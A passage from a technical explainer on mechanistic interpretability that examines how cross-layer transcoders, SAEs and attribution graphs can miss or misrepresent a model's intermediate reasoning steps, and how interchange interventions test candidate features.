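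Ameisen and colleagues hoped that training CLTs on varied data, and having them reconstruct every layer's activations instead of just the final output, would keep them close to the model's own mechanisms. The small network's CLT fully met both conditions, since the training data contained every valid input and the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly.

Even if both circuits always give the same answer, the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model took an intermediate step. The circuits can also disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the shortcut consists of four features such as $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, one for each true case. These match the real network on all 16 inputs. But on (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the real network has $u_1 = 2$ and $z = 1$, while the shortcut gives 0. Testing unfamiliar inputs can therefore expose a false circuit, but it can't prove that a circuit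 is right, because two different procedures can agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

### Memorized data points in a single layer

Per-layer transcoders can also get the mechanism wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example with only one layer. The layer takes a vector and replaces each coordinate with its absolute value, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate can do exactly:

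$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily finds the right features. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, using the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognizes $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

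For example, with $\lambda = 4$ and $b = 11$, this feature is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2.75. At $p$ they add up to 3, so its activation is 1 and its output is correct. This one feature replaces the three that are active at $p$ in the true solution. The ordinary features for those coordinates shifted so that they stayed off at $p$.

Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*. It would be accurate if the model had memorized $p$, but the absolute-value function treats $p$ like any other input, so the memorization comes entirely from the transcoder. Such features require both repetition of a data point and pressure towards sparsity, and in Olah's tests the product of the two determined whether they formed.

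The proposed remedy uses the *Jacobian*, the table of slopes that shows how much each output changes when each input changes. At $p$, raising the second coordinate should change only the second output. With the datapoint feature above, it changes the first three outputs, each with a slope of 4. Olah therefore adds a penalty for the squared difference between the Jacobians of the real layer and the transcoder:

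$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Computing full Jacobians would take too long for a large model, so the training compares their effects on random vectors instead. In the toy model, this training removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

Olah notes that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have steep slopes but are barely active. He also notes that a perfect match may be undesirable in a model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will include small effects on those other features that a transcoder should probably leave out. Olah asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary and have low confidence in it.

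It isn't obvious how to extend the remedy to CLTs. Matching the slopes of each layer separately would expose the missing step in the XOR network, because $z$ depends on the $u$ values and the CLT has no layer 1 feature that reflects this dependence. But it would also penalize every CLT feature that writes to a later layer without reading from it, including those that correctly merge several layers' contributions to the same result.

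### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. If CLTs favour early features that write to many layers, more features should be active in early layers than in late ones. The XOR network paper tested this on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders with otherwise matching training had similar numbers at every layer, so the imbalance seems to come from the cross-layer design.

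This skew toward early layers may be less extreme in larger models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features per token across the whole model, so the number at each layer can vary. Layer 3 had an average of 13.8 active features, more than expected given how easy that layer is to reconstruct, and layer 36 had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues also attribute this to early features writing to later layers. But the average peaked at 14.4 features in layer 16, so this CLT still represents a lot of computation in the middle of the model. The counts don't show whether any particular step is missing.

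A second test measured how much the features at each layer contributed to Gemma 2 2B's top prediction, over several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. This comparison is weaker than the one for GPT-2 because it used ready-made dictionaries from different teams, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

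The researchers also compared the two kinds of graph on the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which Gemma 2 2B has memorized from the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph for the word "sell" has two main groups of features. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. In the CLT graph, features for "sell" connect mostly to features at layers 0 and 1 that encode individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. The model therefore appears to combine general grammar with memorized text in the per-layer graph, but only to look up the memorized text in the CLT graph.

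Some evidence suggests that the grammar features are real. They were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence the model can't have memorized. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder. But these features are at layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model and promote a class of next words, so they are closer to output features than to features for a bridge entity like Texas.

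The researchers call their evidence from real models "preliminary" and say that the two kinds of transcoder "sometimes" imply sharply different circuits. They accept that the CLT could be right about the licence and that the extra structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a case closer to a missing bridge. In their per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other across layers. The CLT graph does not show this exchange. They write that the CLT is unfaithful on this point if the exchange also happens in the underlying model.

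CLTs sometimes keep the intermediate step. For example, the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept the Texas features on the Dallas prompt. Training rewards a CLT for skipping steps, but it also rewards reconstructing activations, and a feature for Texas is useful on many other prompts.

### Checking a direct edge in a graph

A direct edge from an input feature to an output feature can mean that the model takes a shortcut, or that the transcoder has skipped a step the model takes. The Dallas graph has such an edge alongside the path through Texas. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two routes in a graph for Gemma 2 2B. Swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku confirmed the route through Texas, but it didn't show how much of the direct route the model itself uses.

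The easiest check is to build a graph for the same prompt with per-layer transcoders. If Texas appears in that graph but not in the CLT graph, the direct edge is suspect. If Texas appears in neither, a shortcut in the model is somewhat more likely. But a per-layer graph can also lose a step, because one missing feature in a long chain breaks the path.

Counting the CLT's active features at each layer also helps. If a layer has almost none, but ablating its neurons changes the answer, the CLT is using features from earlier layers to reproduce that layer's output.

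The most direct test is to intervene on what one layer passes to the next in the original model. In the XOR network, removing the $u$ values from the layer-1 neuron's input changes $z$ from 1 to 0 on a true input. If the two layers had instead computed their results in parallel from the inputs, as the CLT's circuit implies, $z$ would stay at 1. Ablating the layer-1 neuron itself wouldn't distinguish the two possibilities, because $z$ would disappear in both.

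For the Dallas prompt, the equivalent is to remove the Texas direction from the input to the later layers. Because the CLT may have no Texas feature, the direction has to come from another source, such as a per-layer transcoder, an SAE or a probe. A large drop in the preference for "Austin" would mean the model uses the step, but a small one is less informative because the direction could be wrong or incomplete.

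This kind of test matters most for edges that span many layers. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and the error-corrected replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The direction of the changes was slightly less accurate with larger dictionaries, so training a bigger CLT may not help.

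### Proposed fixes

The unfaithful-circuits researchers propose adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors into one and measuring its length. The penalty for writing to nine layers would then be 9 instead of 3. In the XOR example, the shortcut's penalty without tanh would rise from 1.73 to 2.41, the same as for separate features in the two layers. The researchers considered this the most promising change but hadn't tested it.

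In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, the new rule made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, because it keeps each feature's penalty from exceeding 1, however many layers the feature writes to. In the XOR example, the shortcut's penalty would still be only 0.98 under the new rule, compared with 1.65 for the two separate features.

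Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a window of five layers in an 80-layer model, this would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A feature could still skip a step within its window, but it could not jump from the first layers directly to the output. However, a result that several distant layers build up would again need several features.

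The researchers also suggest penalizing an uneven spread of active features across layers, though this risks creating meaningless features at layers that do little. Zhuo and colleagues found that a CLT with exactly ten active features at every layer left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1% when the number could vary. That is a small loss, but they didn't test whether the even version skipped fewer steps, and its features could still write to later layers without an extra penalty.

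Better scores on the usual measures of graph quality don't show that features follow the model's own steps. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from input to output that travels only through features and never through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues present a pair of graphs for one prompt that score 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs generally score higher in GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues raised the score from 0.58 to 0.62 by letting the number of features vary between layers. These gains mean only that features account for more of the output. The CLT for the XOR network would get a perfect score because it has no reconstruction error.

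## When no layer shows an intermediate step

A search of every layer can find no intermediate step even when the same method finds a known one in a control prompt. Searching the wrong layer is then no longer a good explanation. The model may have answered without the expected step, the dictionary may have no single feature for it, or the step may affect only which positions the attention heads attend to.

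### Answering from a direct association

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate results in 18 two-step tasks, such as giving the birth year of a film's director or the Spanish word for a word's antonym. Each prompt contained ten solved examples without stating the two steps, so the wording didn't push the model towards taking them. The main analysis used Llama 3 3B and only questions where the model got each step and the combination right. Twelve tasks had enough such questions.

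They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the highest reciprocal rank that the intermediate result reached. This score is 1 if the result's best rank was first, 0.5 if it was second, and 0.1 if it was tenth. Nearly every example in the Spanish task showed the English antonym, while almost none in the film task showed the director. Across all the examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result mostly seems to be either prominent or barely visible. Tasks with a visible intermediate result had only slightly higher accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$).

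Their explanation for the direct route is geometric. Suppose that one fixed vector $\mathbf{t}$ takes the embedding of each input close to the unembedding vector of its answer:

$$\mathbf{e}_{x} + \mathbf{t} \approx \mathbf{u}_{\text{answer}}$$

In a made-up example, the embeddings are $(-1, 3)$ for Dallas and $(4, -2)$ for Oakland, and the unembedding vectors are $(0, 5)$ for Austin and $(5, 0)$ for Sacramento. Adding $\mathbf{t} = (1, 2)$ to either city's embedding gives the right capital. The model could do this addition at any layer. Nothing in the calculation represents Texas or California, so a feature ranking would correctly show only input and output features.

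The better a translation like this fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result ($r^2 = 0.65$ for Llama 3 3B, with similar values for four other models). But the translation had to predict only the first token of each answer. Llama 3 has single tokens only for numbers up to about 1,000, so the first token of a birth year covers only its leading digits, which are the same for many directors. This similarity between answers may explain some of the good fits.

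The logit lens can also miss an intermediate result that is present. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar findings with a version of Patchscopes and with interventions, which makes it more likely that the model computes the output directly, without the intermediate step. However, they acknowledge that these methods decode only part of what a model represents.

Models sometimes take an intermediate step that the prompt leaves unstated. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern", in which the country is the unstated link. The model appeared to infer the country first and then its capital, and a very small set of attention heads found the country. Researchers therefore have to test each kind of question to learn whether a model takes the step.

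### Tests that rule out memorized answers

A correct answer to a question about real places doesn't show whether the model used an intermediate step, because its training text may have contained the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* earlier evidence that memorized answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on such questions. To avoid this problem, they invented 693 pairs of facts about who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models on all the facts and on two-step questions about 450 of the pairs, then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243.

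The models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to fully explain this failure. If each fact were equally likely to be stored at any depth, the first would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, but accuracy didn't improve. Training layer 10 to represent the bridge entity, which links the two facts, didn't help either.

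Zhang and colleagues' account would explain this, because the facts behind Balesni and colleagues' 243 test pairs had never been the second step of a training question.

The same models could combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. They could not have memorized an answer about Kevin, so this is strong evidence that they can take the intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues warn that tests can overestimate a model's ability to reason if it has memorized the answers, or underestimate it if the training set-up is artificial.

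Newer models still often fail at two-step questions when they answer without written reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step Wikidata questions from memory, although they had memorized every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts, accuracy was at least 94% on questions with up to three steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, again without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

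Questions like the one about Tesla are useful for interpretability because a model is unlikely to have memorized the combination. If a model answers one reliably but no layer shows the age, a shortcut is a less convincing explanation than it would be for the question about Dallas and Austin.

For an ordinary question, a researcher can test for an intermediate step by editing a single fact, such as making the model name Houston as the capital of Texas. The model's answer to the Dallas question should then change if it gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and stay the same if it uses a stored association between the two cities. The answer can also stay the same for other reasons, so the researcher should first check that the edit works on differently worded questions about the capital of Texas.

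### Many partial rules instead of one result

A model can also take steps the researcher doesn't expect. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features that recorded whether each square held a black or a white piece, but the model tracked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. On Khandelwal and Pavlick's antonym task, a model could translate the word first and then find the translation's antonym, so a search for only the English antonym would miss that step.

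In arithmetic, there may be no single intermediate result to find. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines how four models complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". A person working on paper would subtract digit by digit, borrowing where necessary. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP neurons in layers 16 and above promote the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

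Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If neuron $n$ has activation $h_n$ and writes in the direction $\mathbf{v}_n$, its contributions to the logit of a number $r$ add up with those of the other neurons:

$$y_r = \sum_n h_n\,(\mathbf{v}_n \cdot \mathbf{u}_r)$$

Suppose that three neurons are active for "226 – 68 =". One adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and the third adds 1 to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, gains 3 in total, and every other number gains at most 2. Together the neurons raise the right answer's logit the most, although each one raises the logits of many wrong answers by the same amount.

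Nikankin and colleagues describe the way language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Neurons that respond to a pattern in both numbers tend to promote the answer directly. Others respond to only one of the numbers and often write information for later layers, so they could count as intermediate features. A researcher looking for a borrowed digit or a partial result could easily dismiss these neurons as input features.

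The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by 29% on average, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several relevant types at once lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero.

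The wrong answers are also consistent with this explanation. Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less in total. A model following the written method would probably make different errors, such as leaving out a borrow.

The researchers chose the types of rule themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern. They studied only models that can represent a multi-digit number as one token. Their result concerns a single operation, so it doesn't conflict with the intermediate values 21 and 42 that Anthropic found in a longer calculation. A model could use partial rules for each operation and still pass the result of one operation to the next.

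If a model combined many partial rules, a feature ranking would show a long list of small attributions, with none much larger than the rest. Redundant features can produce a similar list, and in both cases the researcher has to remove features in groups. Unlike partial rules, redundant features all respond to the same thing.

### When the dictionary has no feature for the step

Templeton and colleagues don't believe they found anywhere near all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even at the middle layer. They think it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", and that finding all the features at every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

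Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, and a concept that appeared slightly less than once per 12 million tokens had a 50% chance of having its own. Texas presumably appears far more often, so a missing feature is a poor explanation for the Dallas prompt. It is a good explanation when the intermediate step is a minor novelist.

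Templeton and colleagues tested whether a dictionary covers a concept by giving the model a phrase that names it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five most active features on the last token, had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one responds to, and checked whether any explanation was specific to the concept. The same test works for a bridge entity. If no feature is specific to the entity even when the prompt names it, ranking features on the two-step question can't be expected to find one.

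The sparsity penalty can also make a feature look weaker than it is by shrinking its activation. The feature then ranks lower, and the missing part of its contribution ends up in the reconstruction error.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, replaced activations in OpenLLaMA 3B with an SAE's reconstructions. This changed the model's output distribution about three times as much as random errors of the same size did. The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct therefore seems to contain information the model uses.

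An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests how SAE error could hide an intermediate step. The model had to choose the right verb after a phrase like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". Replacing the SAE error at the last token with its average, at every layer except the final two, lowered the score to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance.

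They then kept the errors at their averages and set selected features back to their normal values. Restoring only the most important feature at layer 18, for a plural subject, had no effect. Restoring the top 25 features there raised the score to about 0.6, and including those at layer 19 raised it to about 0.8. Restoring the top three features in layers 16 to 21 fully restored the score. Without any restoration, averaging the errors lowered the score most in layers 14 to 17.

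The errors in layers 14 to 17 may contain partly built versions of features that the SAEs do not capture until a few layers later, which is the kind of cross-layer superposition the researchers had in mind. The errors could also contain finished features that the SAEs lack, but then about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to lack a feature for something as common as grammatical number.

The repair doesn't settle which is right, because the restored values came from a normal run and already included whatever the model had computed from the errors. The experiment does show that a necessary part of a computation can pass through the error terms at several layers before any feature shows it. A sweep could still find the finished feature at a later layer, unless the model had already used the unfinished version for something else.

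### Results spread over several directions

Sometimes a model represents a result with several features instead of one. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Neither would look like an intermediate result in a ranking. Each might also have only a small effect by itself, so the researcher would need to remove or replace both at once.

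A result can also have a shape that doesn't suit separate features. Templeton and colleagues consider it quite plausible that some features are *multi-dimensional*, meaning that a concept occupies a curve or surface instead of one direction. Days of the week are an easy example to imagine. A model could place them around a circle, with day $k$ (counting Monday as 0) at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

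Moving forward by two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees. Since SAE features can't have negative activations, a dictionary might describe the circle with four features, one for each half of each axis. Thursday, at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, would activate the negative horizontal feature at 0.90 and the positive vertical one at 0.43. Friday, at $(-0.90, -0.43)$, would activate the same horizontal feature just as strongly. Someone labelling the horizontal feature from examples might think it represents the end of the working week. The result "Thursday" would be missing from the ranking even though the model had computed it.

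A sparsity penalty works against this description. On Thursday, separate features for the seven days would have a total activation of 1, whereas the two half-axes add up to 1.33, so an SAE with enough capacity would learn a clean Thursday feature. The problem is more serious for quantities with many possible values. Nikankin and colleagues mention evidence that language models represent numbers by waves of different periods when adding. Each wave corresponds to a circle, and with a period of 10, the position on the circle gives the last digit. They regard this as one part of a larger set of rules.

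To check for such a shape, a researcher can collect the residual stream activations for all seven days of the week and look for a plane in which they form a ring. Replacing one day's position in this plane with another's should then change the model's answer to match the new day, whichever features the dictionary has learned.

Claflin proposes, more radically, that a model stores information in two ways at once. SAE features would capture which concepts are present, and a second, partly non-linear code would capture how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". If intermediate results were stored in this second code, an ordinary SAE would miss them at every layer.

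To test the idea, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA 3B and then a second network to predict its error from the active features. The second network adds a linear part and a part that depends on pairs of features:

$$\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i + \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(\mathbf{v}_i \odot \mathbf{v}_j)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. (In the full design, a small network processes the second sum further.) This reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, and a version that trained everything together reduced it by 41.3%.

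These figures provide little evidence about non-linear codes. In the first experiment, 95.5% of the improvement came from the linear part. Adding $f_i \mathbf{w}_i$ to the SAE's $f_i d_i$ is the same as giving feature $i$ the direction $d_i + \mathbf{w}_i$, so a better decoder could have achieved that share of the improvement. Some of it probably made up for cutting the number of active features from the 1,024 used in training to 250.

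The pairwise part accounted for the other 4.5%. Claflin also found a combined feature that affected formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects couldn't explain ($p = 0.027$). However, that feature was the most sensitive of 7,500 candidates, and the study used one layer of one model. The findings are compatible with a small non-linear component, but they don't show that intermediate results depend on it.

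Texas may be present in a form that no linear method can read. Replacing the whole residual vector with one from another prompt is a better test for this than a non-linear probe, because it doesn't depend on how the model encodes the result. A non-linear probe could itself compute Texas from "Dallas", so its success wouldn't show that the model had done so.

### Steps that decide where attention looks

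Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns leave out steps that only affect where an attention head attends, such as identifying the correct option in a multiple-choice question about the Second World War.

A researcher can calculate the missing part from the same products of queries and keys that Liu and Deng used to find query specialists. On a real prompt, the activations of the two features also count. If the features at the query position have activations $f_i$ and those at the key position $g_j$, then, leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, the score is a sum over pairs:

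$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that compute the head's queries and keys. Each term measures how much one pair of features contributes to the head's attention to that position.

Suppose the answer position has a feature for "looking for the correct option", with an activation of 2. Option B has a feature for "this option is correct", with an activation of 3, and the scaled dot product for this pair of features is 0.5. The pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the attention score for B. If the other three options score 0, B gets 87% of the attention. Without the pair, each option would get 25%.

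A graph with frozen attention treats the 87% as fixed. It multiplies what the head copies from B by 0.87 and doesn't connect the "correct" feature to the answer. Calculating the pairs restores this connection, so the researcher can trace what activated the "correct" feature in the usual way.

To test whether a feature carries an intermediate step by directing attention, one can ablate it twice, once with the attention pattern frozen and once with it free to change. If the answer changes only in the second run, the feature works by directing attention. The ordinary attribution that Templeton and colleagues used accounts for changes in attention, so their rankings are less likely to miss such features, except where saturation makes the gradient small.

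This analysis can be hard to do one head at a time. Templeton and colleagues expect many attention features to be in superposition across heads. If so, each head would show only part of the pattern.

Attention heads can also compute the result itself. If heads find the country, as they appear to in the Gemma 2 27B puzzles, a transcoder has no feature for that operation, because transcoders imitate only the MLP blocks. The country will appear in the graph only if a later MLP feature responds to it. SAEs on attention outputs or the residual stream could show the country directly.

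### Structure in the data or in the computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) object to decomposing activations at all, arguing that it finds structure in the data instead of structure in the model's computation. Some results described earlier support this argument. Many features in GPT-2 small reconstruct common word sequences, and SAEs trained on random networks produce features with good labels.

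A small example shows how this could hide an intermediate step. Suppose that whenever a model reads "Dallas", it writes two perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf{c}$ for the city and $\mathbf{s}$ for the state of Texas. The later layers use only $\mathbf{s}$ to find the capital. An SAE can describe the sum $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}$ in two ways:

| Description | Active features | Sparsity penalty | What the ranking shows |
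|---|---|---|---|
| A city feature and a state feature | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Texas |
| One feature with the direction $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}$ | 1 | √2 = 1.41 | "Dallas" |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. Because the combined feature is active whenever the text mentions Dallas, researchers would label it "Dallas" and treat it as an input feature. It would still receive all the attribution that belongs to Texas. The usual control, replacing Dallas with Oakland, wouldn't reveal the problem, since a plain Dallas feature would also switch off.

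Comparing the features for several cities could reveal the shared direction $\mathbf{s}$. If Houston has a combined feature of the same kind, and the two city directions are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the Dallas and Houston features is 0.5 because both contain $\mathbf{s}$. The similarity between the Dallas and Oakland features would be 0. Cities in the same state could have similar features for other reasons, so the next step would be to remove only the shared direction and see whether the answer changes.

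This arrangement uses one dictionary feature for each Texan city, so it requires a large dictionary and cities common enough to get their own features. The separate California feature on the Kobe Bryant prompt shows that SAEs don't always merge a result with the word that leads to it.

Defenders of SAEs can point to experiments that intervene on features. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that seems to represent the operation of adding. When they gave Claude 3 Sonnet code that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its maximum activation, the model gave the output as 3, the sum of the two numbers. This is hard to explain if the feature only reflects a pattern in the training text, although such strong interventions can have unusual effects.

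Their features also responded to images of the things they represent, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. A dictionary that had memorized common word sequences wouldn't do this. The likely explanation is that the model represents text and images in similar directions and that the SAEs found some of them.

These replies show that some features correspond to something the model uses, but not that a dictionary divides the activations the way the later layers do. A search for intermediate steps depends on that match. Transcoders come closer because they imitate a computation, but they can also pick up structure from the data, as in Olah's toy example, where a transcoder memorized a repeated input.

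### From observation to likely cause

The following table applies when the model answers the prompt correctly and the same method has found a known bridge in a control prompt. More than one cause can apply to the same prompt.

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The bridge appears at another layer or token position | The original analysis looked in the wrong place |
| Editing the second fact changes the answer to a direct question but not to the two-step question | A direct association |
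| Many features with different triggers have small effects, and accuracy collapses only when several kinds are removed | Many partial rules |
| No specific feature is active even when the prompt names the bridge | A missing feature |
| Much of the attribution falls on the reconstruction error, and a recognizable feature appears a few layers later | A result still under construction across layers |
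| Several broad features identify the bridge only in combination | A result spread over several features |
| Related items form a ring or curve, and moving along it changes the answer | A multi-dimensional feature |
| Input features for items with the same bridge share a direction, and removing that direction changes the answer | A result merged into input features |
| Removing a feature changes the answer only when attention is free to change | A step that directs attention |
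| The bridge appears with per-layer transcoders but not with a cross-layer transcoder | A step skipped by the tool |
| A feature for the bridge has almost no attribution but a large ablation effect | Saturation |

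## Testing whether a feature carries an intermediate result

Suppose we have used a ranking, a sweep over layers or an attribution graph to find a feature labelled "Texas" on the Dallas prompt. We can change the prompt to test whether the feature responds to the state rather than to a particular city or answer, and change the feature's activation to test whether later layers use it.

### Changing the prompt

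Five prompts are enough to separate the three kinds of feature in simple cases:

| Prompt | Answer | Dallas feature | Texas feature | "Say Austin" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | Active | Active | Active |
| The capital of the state containing Houston is | Austin | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The flower of the state containing Dallas is the | bluebonnet | Active | Active | Inactive |
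| The capital of the state containing Oakland is | Sacramento | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| The film spy played by Mike Myers is called | Austin Powers | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The Dallas feature fails on the second prompt, which has a different city, and the "say Austin" feature fails on the third, which has a different answer. The answer to the last prompt also starts with "Austin", but the prompt doesn't involve Texas, so a supposed Texas feature that is active there may just promote the word "Austin".

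Dallas and Houston are too few Texan cities for a real test, because a feature for large cities in the southern United States would also be active for both and inactive for Oakland. The set should therefore include small Texan towns, and cities in neighbouring states, such as New Orleans. A feature that detects the names of Texan cities would still pass this test. Describing a city without naming it ("the city where President Kennedy was shot") helps to rule out such a feature, although the model must then also identify the city and may fail.

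As in a sweep over layers, the researcher should check every token from the city onwards. They should test on prompts that were not used to find the feature.

Wrong answers also help test whether a feature carries an intermediate result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. For example, suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Michigan City, which is in Indiana. The correct answer is Indianapolis. If the model answers "Lansing", the capital of Michigan, and that answer depends on a state feature, the Michigan feature should be active. If the Indiana feature is active instead, the model probably reached its answer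 some other way.

### Interchange interventions

A feature that is only a by-product of reading about Dallas could pass all these tests. Researchers can test whether the later layers use a feature by replacing its value with the one it has on another prompt. They call this form of activation patching an *interchange intervention*. The term comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network does.

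The researcher first writes down the supposed algorithm. For the Dallas prompt, it looks up the city's state and then uses the state and the question to look up the answer. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a second prompt, the source, and save the values of the candidate features.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, the base, but set the candidates to the saved values. Let the later layers run as usual.
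3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, giving it the source's state and the base's question.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Let $N_{F \leftarrow c}(b)$ be the model's output on base $b$ when the features $F$ have their values from source $c$, and $A_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ the algorithm's output when its variable $X$ has its value from $c$. The *interchange intervention accuracy* over a set $D$ of prompt pairs is the share on which they agree:

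$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[N_{F \leftarrow c}(b) = A_{X \leftarrow c}(b)\right]$$

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the test with addition. The base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The supposed variable records whether to carry a one, which is true for the base and false for the source. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source should change the answer from 42 to 32.

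The prediction, 32, isn't the answer to either prompt, so copying the source's answer, 77, couldn't be mistaken for a successful swap of the carry. Replacing features with values from a real run also avoids some of the unusual states that zeros or noise can create. However, the model may never produce this combination of one prompt's features with another prompt's remaining activations.

### Swapping Texas for California

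Anthropic's swap in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the same idea. The researchers made a second attribution graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same structure as the Dallas graph, with features for Oakland, California and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the second graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

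They repeated the experiment with features for other places. When the place wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for this prompt.

The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which left them less room to pick groups that happened to work. But they adjusted the strength of the intervention, so the test isn't a strict interchange. A California feature that works at the strength it has on the Oakland prompt is better evidence of an intermediate result than one that works only at several times that strength.

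### Why the swap needs controls

The answer "Sacramento" doesn't show that the swapped features represent a state. Replacing Dallas features with Oakland features should also produce it, and so should replacing "say Austin" with "say Sacramento". The three swaps give different answers only when the base asks a different question. In this table, the source is always the capital question about Oakland:

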